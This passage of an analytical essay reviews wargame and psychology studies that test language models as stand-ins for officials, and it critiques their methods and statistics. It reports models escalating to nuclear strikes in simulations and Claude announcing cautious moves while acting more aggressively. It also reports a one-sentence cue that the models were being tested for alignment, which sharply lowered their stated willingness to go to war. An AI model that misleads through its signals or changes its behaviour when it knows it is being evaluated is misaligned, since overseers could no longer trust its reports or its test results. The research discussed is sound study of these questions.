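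*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer systems. It gave six models the same material that MBA students at American universities had used in four crisis exercises. One exercise was about the Middle East, one about the United States, China and Taiwan, and one about the Arctic, and each of these had two rounds. The fourth, about a wildfire in the United States, had one round. For every actor, such as Qatar or the Red Cross, a group of students picked one economic, one security and one political action per round from short menus.

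The researchers counted how often a model chose exactly what the students had chosen. The students made 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

| Model | Agreement with students, round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

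These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison to how often random choices would match. The menus had three to six options. In the first round of the Taiwan exercise, the American players had five economic, six security and five political options, so random choices would have matched about 19 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, the best models did well in the first round, but in the second some did hardly better than chance.

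These agreement rates also mean little unless we know how often two groups of people would make the same decisions. Solopova and colleagues cannot tell, because only one group of students played each role. A second group playing China might have agreed with the first on 80 per cent of decisions, or on only 50. If it were 50, Gemini's 54 per cent would be as good as the score of another group of students. The results can therefore be used to rank the models against one another, but not against people.

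Exact agreement is also a harsh measure because it gives no credit for similar choices. In the Taiwan exercise, the students who played the United States sanctioned members of the Chinese Communist Party, sailed a ship through the strait to assert freedom of navigation, and proposed a summit. Gemini reduced semiconductor exports to China by 10 per cent, chose the same naval operation, and organised a phone call with Chinese officials. It scores one out of three, and its phone call counts as just as wrong as lifting every tariff on Chinese goods would have.

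The instructors had graded every action on a six-level scale of severity, which allows a less strict comparison. Students and models both tended to choose harsher actions in the second round. The increase was moderate among students, while among the models it was strongest for Mistral and weakest for Qwen. A user could therefore have got too much or too little escalation, depending on which model they chose.

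The models also agreed slightly more with one another than with the students. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the students as a seventh rater. The gap between models and students is larger than this 0.02 drop, because 15 of the 21 pairs of raters in the second figure are still pairs of models. Treating agreement among several models as a sign of what people would do is therefore risky, because the models may share the same mistake.

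### One author for every side

The study's most striking result is that agreement between models and people fell from one round to the next. Solopova and colleagues suggest that both start from the same rules of thumb but update their strategies differently as the situation grows more complicated. They may be right, but the study's design also allows two less interesting explanations.

One difference concerns the prompt, which addresses the model as an analyst at a think tank and asks for every actor's decisions in both rounds in a single reply. Each group of students spoke for one actor, heard what the others had done in the first round, and discussed it before choosing again. A model that followed the prompt was never told what the students had done, so its second round continued a first round it had made up.

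Suppose the students playing the United States only sanction a few party members, while the model playing the United States halves its semiconductor exports. The students and the model then face different provocations when they play China, so a difference in their responses is not evidence that the model reacts to provocation differently from humans. A fairer test would give the model the students' actual first-round results before asking for its next move. Any remaining drop in agreement would then come from the model's reactions.

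Having a model decide for every side also removes much of what makes a crisis dangerous. The students who played Taiwan could not know what the students who played China were planning, but the model wrote both plans, so it could not be surprised by a rival or misread one. At best, such a test shows whether a model can write a plausible history of the crisis. It does not show whether the model could stand in for a minister, who has to act without knowing what the other side will do.

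The other explanation is that the mix of decisions changed. Of the four exercises, the wildfire one produced the highest agreement and the Arctic one the lowest. The wildfire exercise had only one round, so its 18 decisions count only toward the first-round scores. Gemini matched the students on 34 of 63 decisions in round one. If, for illustration, it matched them on 15 of the 18 wildfire decisions, it matched them on only 19 of the other 45, or 42 per cent. Its fall to 33 per cent in round two would then be 9 points, less than half the 21 points in the table. With 45 decisions, a score of 33 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a 9-point fall could easily be chance.

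I doubt the mix explains everything. Mistral matched 30 of the students' decisions in the first round. Even if those included every wildfire decision, it would have matched 27 per cent of the rest, still above its 16 per cent in the second round. But the study does not establish that models agree less with people as a crisis goes on.

### Two councils, two endings

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in December 2023. The institute adapted the Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait scenario, so the story closely resembles the one in Lamparth's study. Nine people, many of them former officials, played the deputies of the US National Security Council. GPT-4 played the same nine roles, identified by title and without biographies. Institute staff played China and responded separately to the choices of the human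 and GPT-4 councils over three turns.

The game opens with a disabled American destroyer surrounded by Chinese vessels. The human council ordered the fleet to reach the ship and permitted lethal force if nothing else worked. GPT-4 ordered the fleet to avoid offensive action, respond only to direct threats and keep communication open with the Chinese.

In the second turn, China blocked trade routes and jammed communications. The human players recalled the US Navy's escorts of tankers in the Persian Gulf during the 1980s. They prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait and ordered a cyber operation against the jamming. GPT-4 strengthened Taiwan's cyber defences, increased diplomatic pressure and imposed limited sanctions on Chinese commanders, but never recommended escorts.

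By the third turn, someone had disabled an American satellite and Chinese troops were gathering near Kinmen and Matsu, two small Taiwanese-held island groups near the Chinese coast. The human players judged the islands indefensible and refused to authorise force for them, but warned that they would defend Taiwan's main island and treat an attack on a satellite as an act of war. GPT-4, which had been more cautious than the human players until then, raised military readiness and prepared a rapid response in case China moved against the islands.

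The Chinese team then backed down when it faced the human council but invaded the islands when it faced GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones conclude from the debriefings that China's players thought the human council was more willing to fight, and that GPT-4 showed firmness too late to change their minds.

The evidence for this appealing account of deterrence has weaknesses. Americans played the Chinese side, and they were not fully separated from the human council's meetings, so they may have judged its resolve partly from what they heard there. GPT-4 also left many questionnaires unfinished. In the first turn, for example, it ranked the goals of only four of its nine deputies. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems and add that a different prompt might have produced a more or less escalatory council.

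The largest problem is that each council played only once. If a council orders escorts in its only game, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often it would do so runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. If half of all human councils would order escorts, two human councils would disagree about escorts half the time, so a single disagreement between a human council and a model council is little evidence that models choose differently. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, observe that small runs with uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming and would be unacceptable in other sciences.

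One game can still show that a behavior is possible. In this one, GPT-4 reversed its posture in the middle of the crisis and left required forms blank. It also kept the safety of American personnel as its first priority long after the destroyer was moving again, while the human players turned to the wider stakes. One game can also suggest a cause worth testing. Only the human players brought up the tanker escorts of the 1980s, although GPT-4's training data presumably contained plenty about them. More games could test whether models generally fail to apply precedents they can recite, and running the model's side would cost very little.

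The human players also said they would have adopted some of GPT-4's ideas, such as its plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, if anybody had suggested them. That counts in favour of GPT-4 as an adviser, but each of those ideas was a wrong prediction of what this council would do.

### ChatGPT as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game the same institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve countries faced a Russia played by what the report calls "ChatGPT 4.0". In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the alliance has to decide how to interpret the move.

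The prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime, and adjusted them as events unfolded. A violent act by NATO, for instance, added 0.1 to the defence ministry's influence. Each possible action carried a penalty for the risk of escalation. The approach resembles the one RAND's programmers used for their artificial Soviet leaders in the 1980s.

The model produced coordinated sets of moves over five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés recognised the style, but they disagreed over some of the moves, with some wanting to press on and others wanting restraint.

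No human team played Russia, so the model's choices could not be compared with human ones. Wolfe relied instead on the judgement of the attachés and four outside experts on Russia, which tests whether informed people found the model's behaviour believable. They found it coherent but too reasonable. The model made no nuclear threats and never did anything disproportionate or theatrical, whereas the experts expected a Kremlin that swings between restraint and sudden risk-taking. It also made factual mistakes. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime convention that does not provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

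Wolfe says the prompt penalised escalation, so the game is weak evidence that language models play Russia timidly. The prompt also contained no account of Putin's temperament and left out the GRU, the military intelligence service behind many of Russia's more reckless operations. A human player with the same instructions might well have been just as measured. The game shows that informed people will accept much of what a well-prompted model does as Russian behaviour, and that they can say fairly precisely where it stops being convincing. It does not show how often a real Russian government would have made the same moves.

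When a game has no human players, researchers can use the historical record as another benchmark. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the actions of eight models in a game about Greenland with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those governments made their decisions under real danger, but none of them faced the crisis in the game. Researchers must also match historical acts to the game's options, and the result will depend partly on how they do it.

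### Which way do the models err?

When models and human players have faced the same crisis, they have usually agreed on much of the initial response. Opening moves are probably easier to match than later ones. A first briefing tends to have a few sensible answers, such as holding fire unless fired upon, and a model trained on enough text about crises will find them. Later decisions depend on what has already happened and on what each side thinks the other intends.

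Small disagreements also add up. Gemini matched 54 per cent of decisions in the first round of Solopova's exercises. If each match were independent, a model with that rate would reproduce all three of an actor's choices in a round only about one time in six. In a game where choices affect what happens next, the model and the people would soon face different crises. Lamparth's fixed second move prevents this, which may be one reason the study's results look orderly.

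The models err in different directions, so a user can't fix their errors with a single correction. GPT-4o was more aggressive than the human teams when it simulated long debates, but it was also more likely than they were to hold fire until fired upon. GPT-4 was milder than the human council at George Mason for two turns, then more willing to prepare a defence of two island groups that the council had written off. The students escalated more than some of the 2026 models and less than others.

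Changing the prompt can also shift models' answers by as much as many of the gaps between models and people. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models, but no human players, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling the models in one extra sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 21 to 7. A study that found models 10 points more warlike than people without that sentence could find them less warlike than people with it.

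A correction based on one game is not safe to apply to another, and one based on the opening turns of a game is not safe to apply to later turns of the same game. At George Mason, GPT-4 seemed too cautious in the first two turns, but pushing it toward firmness would have moved it further from the human council on Kinmen and Matsu.

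## Do models respond to pressure as people do?

Most wargames that compare people with models give the players time to think and nothing personal to fear. In real crises, officials are often rushed and afraid. A stand-in therefore has to match both the choices an official would make when calm and the way those choices would shift under pressure. People do not all shift in the same direction, and how they shift depends on the kind of pressure.

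### What pressure does to people

Some of the best-known evidence from a real crisis comes from the political scientist Ole Holsti, who analysed documents that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War began in 1914. As tension grew, the leaders wrote more about time running out. They also saw fewer options for themselves, while they thought their opponents still had plenty. Leaders who think this way will expect the other side to concede.

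Laboratory experiments can isolate one pressure at a time. The economists Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann reported in 2013 that a short time limit did not change people's attitude to risk when they could only win money, but made them more cautious when they could only lose it. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, by contrast, pooled laboratory studies of acute stress in 2016 and found that stressed people took somewhat more risks and chased rewards more, even where this was a bad strategy. Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues found in 2011 that a night without sleep made volunteers care less about avoiding losses and more about making gains.

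If a model responds to pressure as the people in these studies did, it should become more careful about losses when it has to hurry and less careful when it plays an exhausted official. A model that becomes more aggressive whenever its prompt sounds tense will get the first of these wrong. However, the volunteers in such experiments usually play for small sums, so the results may describe an experienced minister poorly.

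### Four seconds or fifteen

A fair test would put people and models under the same pressure. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, came close by asking whether somebody has broken a rule, a question that judges face. In one typical story, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but respects its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse.

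The human results came from an earlier experiment, in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. People who had to hurry gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and less to its text, than people who had to wait. Breaking the text raised the share who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the group that waited. Breaking the purpose raised it by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the group that waited.

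Nunes and colleagues gave models the same kind of story with a reminder that they had only 4 seconds to answer, or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The reminder could not hurry a model, because each valid answer was a single number, which takes the same computation either way. Of four models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not respond to the reminder, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus responded partly as people do. When only the text of a rule had been broken, Gemini classified the case as a violation 54 per cent of the time with the 4-second reminder and 70 per cent with the 15-second one, and Claude's rate also rose. When only the purpose had been broken, Gemini's rate hardly changed, and Claude's rose from 18 per cent with the 4-second reminder to 24 per cent with the 15-second one, the opposite of the change seen in people.

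The reminder changed the answers of all four newer and cheaper models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini). Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the human pattern for both text and purpose. But these changes depended heavily on the wording of the rest of the prompt and on how the researchers numbered the answers. The basic effects of text and purpose on the models' answers were much steadier.

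Nunes and colleagues think that a model may show a better grasp of rules by ignoring the reminder, since the shortage of time does not affect it. That is a good argument if the model is an adviser, but a model standing in for an official is faulty if it ignores time pressure, because the official cannot ignore it.

The researchers also varied how much a model reasoned before answering, which is probably the closest a model comes to actual time pressure. Most models showed no detectable change. OpenAI's GPT-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they reasoned more, whereas people had given more weight to its text after a pause.

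Urgent wording tends to make models write less. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models gave shorter answers when the prompt stressed urgency, with an average reduction of 10.6 per cent on easy science questions and 5.5 per cent on very hard ones. In a crisis game, a side effect of shorter answers could be mistaken for a reaction to pressure. The models in Lamparth's Taiwan Strait game became more aggressive when they wrote longer discussions, so a tense prompt might make a model milder just by making it write less.

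### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The best-known recent test of models in a nuclear crisis, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, had no human players. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival invented nuclear powers, two models at a time. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

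The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and more warheads (1,944 to Beta's 347), and Beta has the larger army. The persona prompts describe Alpha's leader as a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak, and Beta's as a cunning party veteran who likes dramatic gestures.

Each turn in Payne's (2026) *Shall we play a game?* has three steps. The model first reflects on the situation, the opponent's credibility, and its own ability to forecast. It then predicts the opponent's next move and states its confidence. Finally, it announces an intention (the signal), chooses a move (the action), and explains how the move fits its forecast. Payne had the models write all this out to learn why they decided as they did, as well as what they decided.

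Both sides move at the same time, and each sees the other's signal only on the next turn. A signal therefore cannot mislead the other side on the turn a model sends it, but over several turns, signals build or ruin the model's reputation.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Above them are a return to the starting positions, eleven non-nuclear steps from formal protests to all-out conventional war, and ten nuclear steps. Payne gave every option a number: −95 for surrender, 0 for the starting positions, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers. After any choice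 at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

The gap between signal and action shows how far a model's announcements could be trusted. GPT-5.2's action was within 50 points of its signal 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's actions usually matched its signals low on the ladder, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne calls this cunning, and Claude's written reasoning often sounds cunning. But a model that wrote cautious announcements and chose bold moves, without any plan connecting the two, would produce the same numbers.

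### What the deadlines changed

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
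| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Claude's collapse was hardly a reaction to pressure, because it escalated about equally far in open-ended games and games with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation ladder was around 850, a threat against major cities. GPT-5.2 changed much more, with its median peak rising from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline. A win rate depends on both players, so it is a poor measure of how one of them handles pressure.

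In one game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. It then ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20, describing them in its written reasoning as "strictly limited". An accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

The numbers are small. If deadlines made no difference, splits as lopsided as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still turn up about 6 times in 100. The two results also overlap, because three of GPT-5.2's wins are also Claude's losses.

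Payne acknowledges a bigger problem: the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about wavering allies and rising powers. In one of the deadline games, the models read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that then used nuclear weapons may have been responding more to this advice than to the deadline.

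The story about mining permits is more informative because it did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still escalated to at least a limited nuclear strike in both games that used this story. So either the deadline or the rule that whoever led at the deadline took everything probably did matter.

GPT-5.2 was running out of turns in which to recover, but it had no less time to think on the last turn than on the first, so this was not time pressure in the sense of the human experiments. The nearest human counterpart is the willingness to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. Testing this would require people in the same losing position.

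No model chose any of the eight concessions, with or without a deadline. The mildest option they chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 45 of their choices (6.9 per cent). Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that training may make surrender hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the game's rules penalized concessions. Each turn, the side higher on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that conceded lost ground at once unless the other side conceded as much. In the stories, backing down would also drive away allies or invite challenges around the world. People playing to win under those rules might have refused to concede too, but no people played, so there is no way to tell whether the models conceded less than people would.

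The widely reported figure of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games may include games in which no one used a nuclear weapon. Payne counts any game that reached 450 or higher on the ladder, but the steps at 850 and 950 are threats. By Payne's account, a side made such a threat three times when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon.

The models' reasoning often sounds like that of leaders in a real crisis. They wrote that they could not risk looking weak and that their chance would not return. Payne treats such passages as support for theories about rising and declining powers. But Claude cited the scenario as the source of the claim that the opportunity might not come again, and repeating a briefing in a worried tone does not show that a model responds to worry as people do.

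### Models that found a way out

Payne's game had a precursor with much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu that ran from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one.

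All five models, which date from 2023, escalated at the start even without provocation. None de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, and GPT-3.5's average score more than doubled. The four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without a provocation, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training used them in about 7 per cent.

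League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results when they had models play two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and could make any move. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways to avoid war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

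League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. They also present their explanation, that escalation comes from a game's objectives, as a hypothesis. But even a few runs are enough to show that models do not always escalate in a nuclear crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports similar results from other simulations, in which nuclear use was usually limited. Those simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, while every one of Payne's games produced a winner.

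### Training text or the rules of the game?

The rival explanation is that the behavior comes from the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or living with defeat. Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence requires it, and voicing their doubts in private, where they don't become training data. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar cause two years earlier.

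If Panda and Reddie are right, a model imitates how officials and strategists write about nuclear war, which differs from how officials act. Models would then be bad stand-ins even in a well-designed game. If League and Dawson are right, the problem is the design of the game, and models might be better stand-ins in a better game.

Their own game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since the players had no assigned goal and no action menu. League and Dawson therefore propose to take one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and to vary only these two things. That makes four versions of the game, and each explanation predicts a different result:

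| Source of the escalation | Versions with frequent nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Training text alone | All four |
| An assigned goal | The two with an assigned goal |
| An action menu | The two with a menu |
| A goal and a menu in combination | Only the one with both |

They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one their game suggested. With 300 runs, 75 for each version, the effect of an assigned goal on the rate of nuclear use would have a margin of error of at most 11 percentage points. The margin for the combined effect, meaning how much more an assigned goal matters when there is also a menu, would be about 23 points, so testing the last row of the table would take more runs.

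The experiment would still not test the effect of the training text directly, because all four versions use a model trained on the same books. An assigned goal might cause escalation because those books describe coercion as the way to reach goals. To separate the effect of the goal from that of the training text, researchers would need to train copies of a model on different texts, for example with many more accounts of negotiated endings, and run each copy through all four versions. They should also vary Payne's rule that the more aggressive side gains territory, since it could encourage escalation independently of goals or menus.

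Evidence counts against the simplest versions of both explanations. Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals and reran their game without any provocation. GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions became significantly rarer, as League and Dawson would expect. But the average escalation score did not change significantly for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude 2, with 10 runs of each version, so goals cannot have been the whole cause.

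Including nuclear use among the options is not enough to make models choose it often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in which they had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Each scenario involved a single decision, with no score and no opponent who would reply.

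GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's game. If it had used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions in Payne's game, as it did in this test, it would have used them at least once in about 20 per cent of games of 11 turns, the average length with a deadline. Instead, it reached 450 or higher in every game with a deadline. Some of this may be threats rather than use, and the stories differ, but the gap is too large to explain by a disposition that GPT-5.2 carries from one setting to the next, so something about Payne's game must have mattered a great deal.

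But training text matters too. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Since only the country changed, the difference must have come from what the models learned in training. Some such differences were sensible. Several answers on behalf of China, for example, cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

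*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the text in another way. The researcher wrote nine rounds of a fictional conflict in advance, asked models to decide only the tenth, and varied only the language. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and that side could win without risk. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The rules were the same in both languages, so they cannot explain the difference.

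League and Dawson themselves saw models stick to their training text. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. It therefore seems most likely that the two explanations work together, with a goal or scoring rule steering the model toward the part of its training text that deals with coercion.

These results can't show whether models differ from people until people play the four versions too. Human players also respond to the design of a game, as the opposite endings of RAND's two games in the 1950s suggest. If people ordered to settle a dispute on their own terms also resort to nuclear weapons, then the models in League and Dawson's third version behaved like human players, however alarming the result. Panda and Reddie say that games between models provide data about models, not people. That is true of all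 the games between models described here, but only because nobody also ran them with people.

### Nothing to lose

A more basic objection is that a model has no life, career or country to lose. Cohen argues that people treat a wargame as a test of survival, whether a soldier's or a civilisation's, and that they bring grudges and favourites into it. A model only optimises its output. Payne suggests that the long restraint over nuclear weapons may rest partly on a visceral horror that models do not feel. On this view, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have handled the Cuban missile crisis differently if they had felt no fear.

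Human wargame players face no real danger either. If that disqualified a player, it would also disqualify the human experts against whom researchers judge the models. League and Dawson add that human players lean toward action in a way that real leaders do not, which suggests that the lack of danger affects people too.

But a fictional crisis can frighten people, at least a little. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Players may also have a reputation at stake if colleagues or superiors are watching. The pressure on human players is therefore somewhere between that on a model and that on a president.

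A model can stand in for an official without feeling fear if it chooses as a frightened person would, much as a novelist can write a convincing coward without being one. The question is whether telling the model about the stakes changes its choices in the same direction, and by the same amount, as real stakes would change an official's.

Early evidence suggests that they do not. Rivera and colleagues told models in one version of their game that a nuclear strike on their nation would shut them down permanently, and in another that the game was a simulation with no effect on human lives. Neither message significantly changed the average escalation score. GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent actions after being told that no lives were at risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the stakes had been making it cautious.

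Jensen and colleagues raised the stakes for newer models by adding one sentence saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear threats and use rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase may be a response to the danger or to the suggestion of a strike. They also had no human answers for comparison, and it is not obvious what people would do. Danger to the whole nation might make some officials more careful and others desperate. According to a RUSI publication that draws on both model simulations and tabletop exercises, nuclear use is most plausible when a situation is critical but does not threaten a state's existence.

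The objection now rests mostly on what people believe about fear, but researchers could test part of it without putting anybody in danger. They could give some human teams in a crisis game something modest to lose, such as a cash bonus or the good opinion of a superior who reads the transcript, and describe the same stakes to the models. If the stakes changed the teams' orders but not the models', that would support the objection.

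## Do models share people's biases, alone and in groups?

In psychology, a bias is a tendency to judge the same facts differently because of something that should not matter, such as whether a briefing counts the lives saved or the lives lost. Officials have biases too, so an accurate stand-in has to reproduce them. Biases are easier to test than reactions to a nuclear crisis because psychologists have run experiments on biased judgement for decades and know how people answered. A researcher only has to give a model the same text and check whether the same change in wording affects its answers.

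### The record on ordinary people

The broadest test of this kind, cited by Hullman and colleagues, is Cui, Li and Zhou (2024). *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* repeated 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which one feature of a scenario alters the effect of another. They did worse on experiments about race, gender or ethics. When people had shown no significant effect, the models still produced a significant one 68 to 83 per cent of the time.

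These false positives matter as much as the hits, because an effect in a model is weak evidence of an effect in people if the model often shows effects that people don't. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only GPT-4, people had shown a significant effect in 76.7 per cent of the tests and GPT-4 did so in 86.5 per cent. GPT-4 also showed an effect in 71.6 per cent of the tests in which people had shown none. These figures imply that it showed an effect in about 91 per cent of the tests in which people had shown one.

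Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a detail in a briefing affects people's choices. If GPT-4 reacts to that detail, the chance rises only to 56 per cent (0.91 / (0.91 + 0.716)). If GPT-4 doesn't react, the chance falls to about 24 per cent. A model that reacts to nearly everything is therefore more informative when it doesn't react, but this is rare.

The 91 per cent is also well above the 75 per cent of main effects that GPT-4 reproduced, presumably because an effect counts as reproduced only if its direction is right. If so, GPT-4's responses shifted significantly in the wrong direction for about one in six of the changes that had affected people's responses.

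Cui and colleagues suggest that the false positives may be real effects that the human studies missed. A study with too few participants can miss a small effect, and GPT-4 may detect it because its answers contain less noise. This must sometimes be true, but the lack of noise is itself a difference from people. GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones for 97 per cent of the effects. When answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference passes a significance test. Researchers can also run a model as often as they like, and with enough runs almost any difference becomes significant.

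The published experiments are also an imperfect measure of how people behave. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* summarises a project in which 292 researchers retested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings held up, often with weaker effects. The models reproduced a larger share of the findings in Cui's collection, but the two projects covered different studies, so the rates are not strictly comparable. If the experiments in Cui's collection replicate about as often as those in the retesting project, some of the published effects that the models reproduced would not appear in a new group of people.

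The models' effects differed from people's more in size than in direction. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship, GPT-4's effects averaged 0.32 and people's averaged 0.24. In the later version, which covers three models, the models' effects were two to three times as large as people's on a related scale. Shrinking every model result by the same factor would make many results worse, because GPT-4 overshot the human effect in about 52 per cent of cases but undershot it in 29 per cent.

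GPT-4 was more likely to get the size of an effect right when the human participants were online workers than when researchers had recruited them in other ways. Cui and colleagues suggest that online workers treat a scenario as hypothetical, much as a model does, while people with a direct connection to the task respond differently. If they are right, models may be less accurate at simulating officials such as defence ministers, who have a very direct connection to the decisions being studied.

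### Good at ranking, bad at measuring

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a more favourable result for the models in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, had GPT-4 simulate the responses of such a sample under each condition, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects. *Nature* has since published a revised version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In that version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

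The correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage, the recall of a test's answers from training data, cannot fully explain it. The experiments in Cui's collection all came from prominent journals, so we cannot rule out leakage as the full explanation for those results.

GPT-4 still exaggerated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* version. This can happen even when the correlation is high, because correlation measures only whether a model puts changes in the right order and spaces them in proportion. If three changes to a briefing move people by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model by 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. It would also be 1 if the model moved by 12, 14 and 16 points, although the smallest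 of those effects is six times too large.

The two large projects are therefore compatible, because a model can be good at predicting which of two messages is more persuasive but bad at predicting when neither will persuade anyone. Ranking was also harder in megastudies, which are very large trials that compare many interventions at once. Across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley adds that combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which is a good reason for analysts to keep human forecasts.

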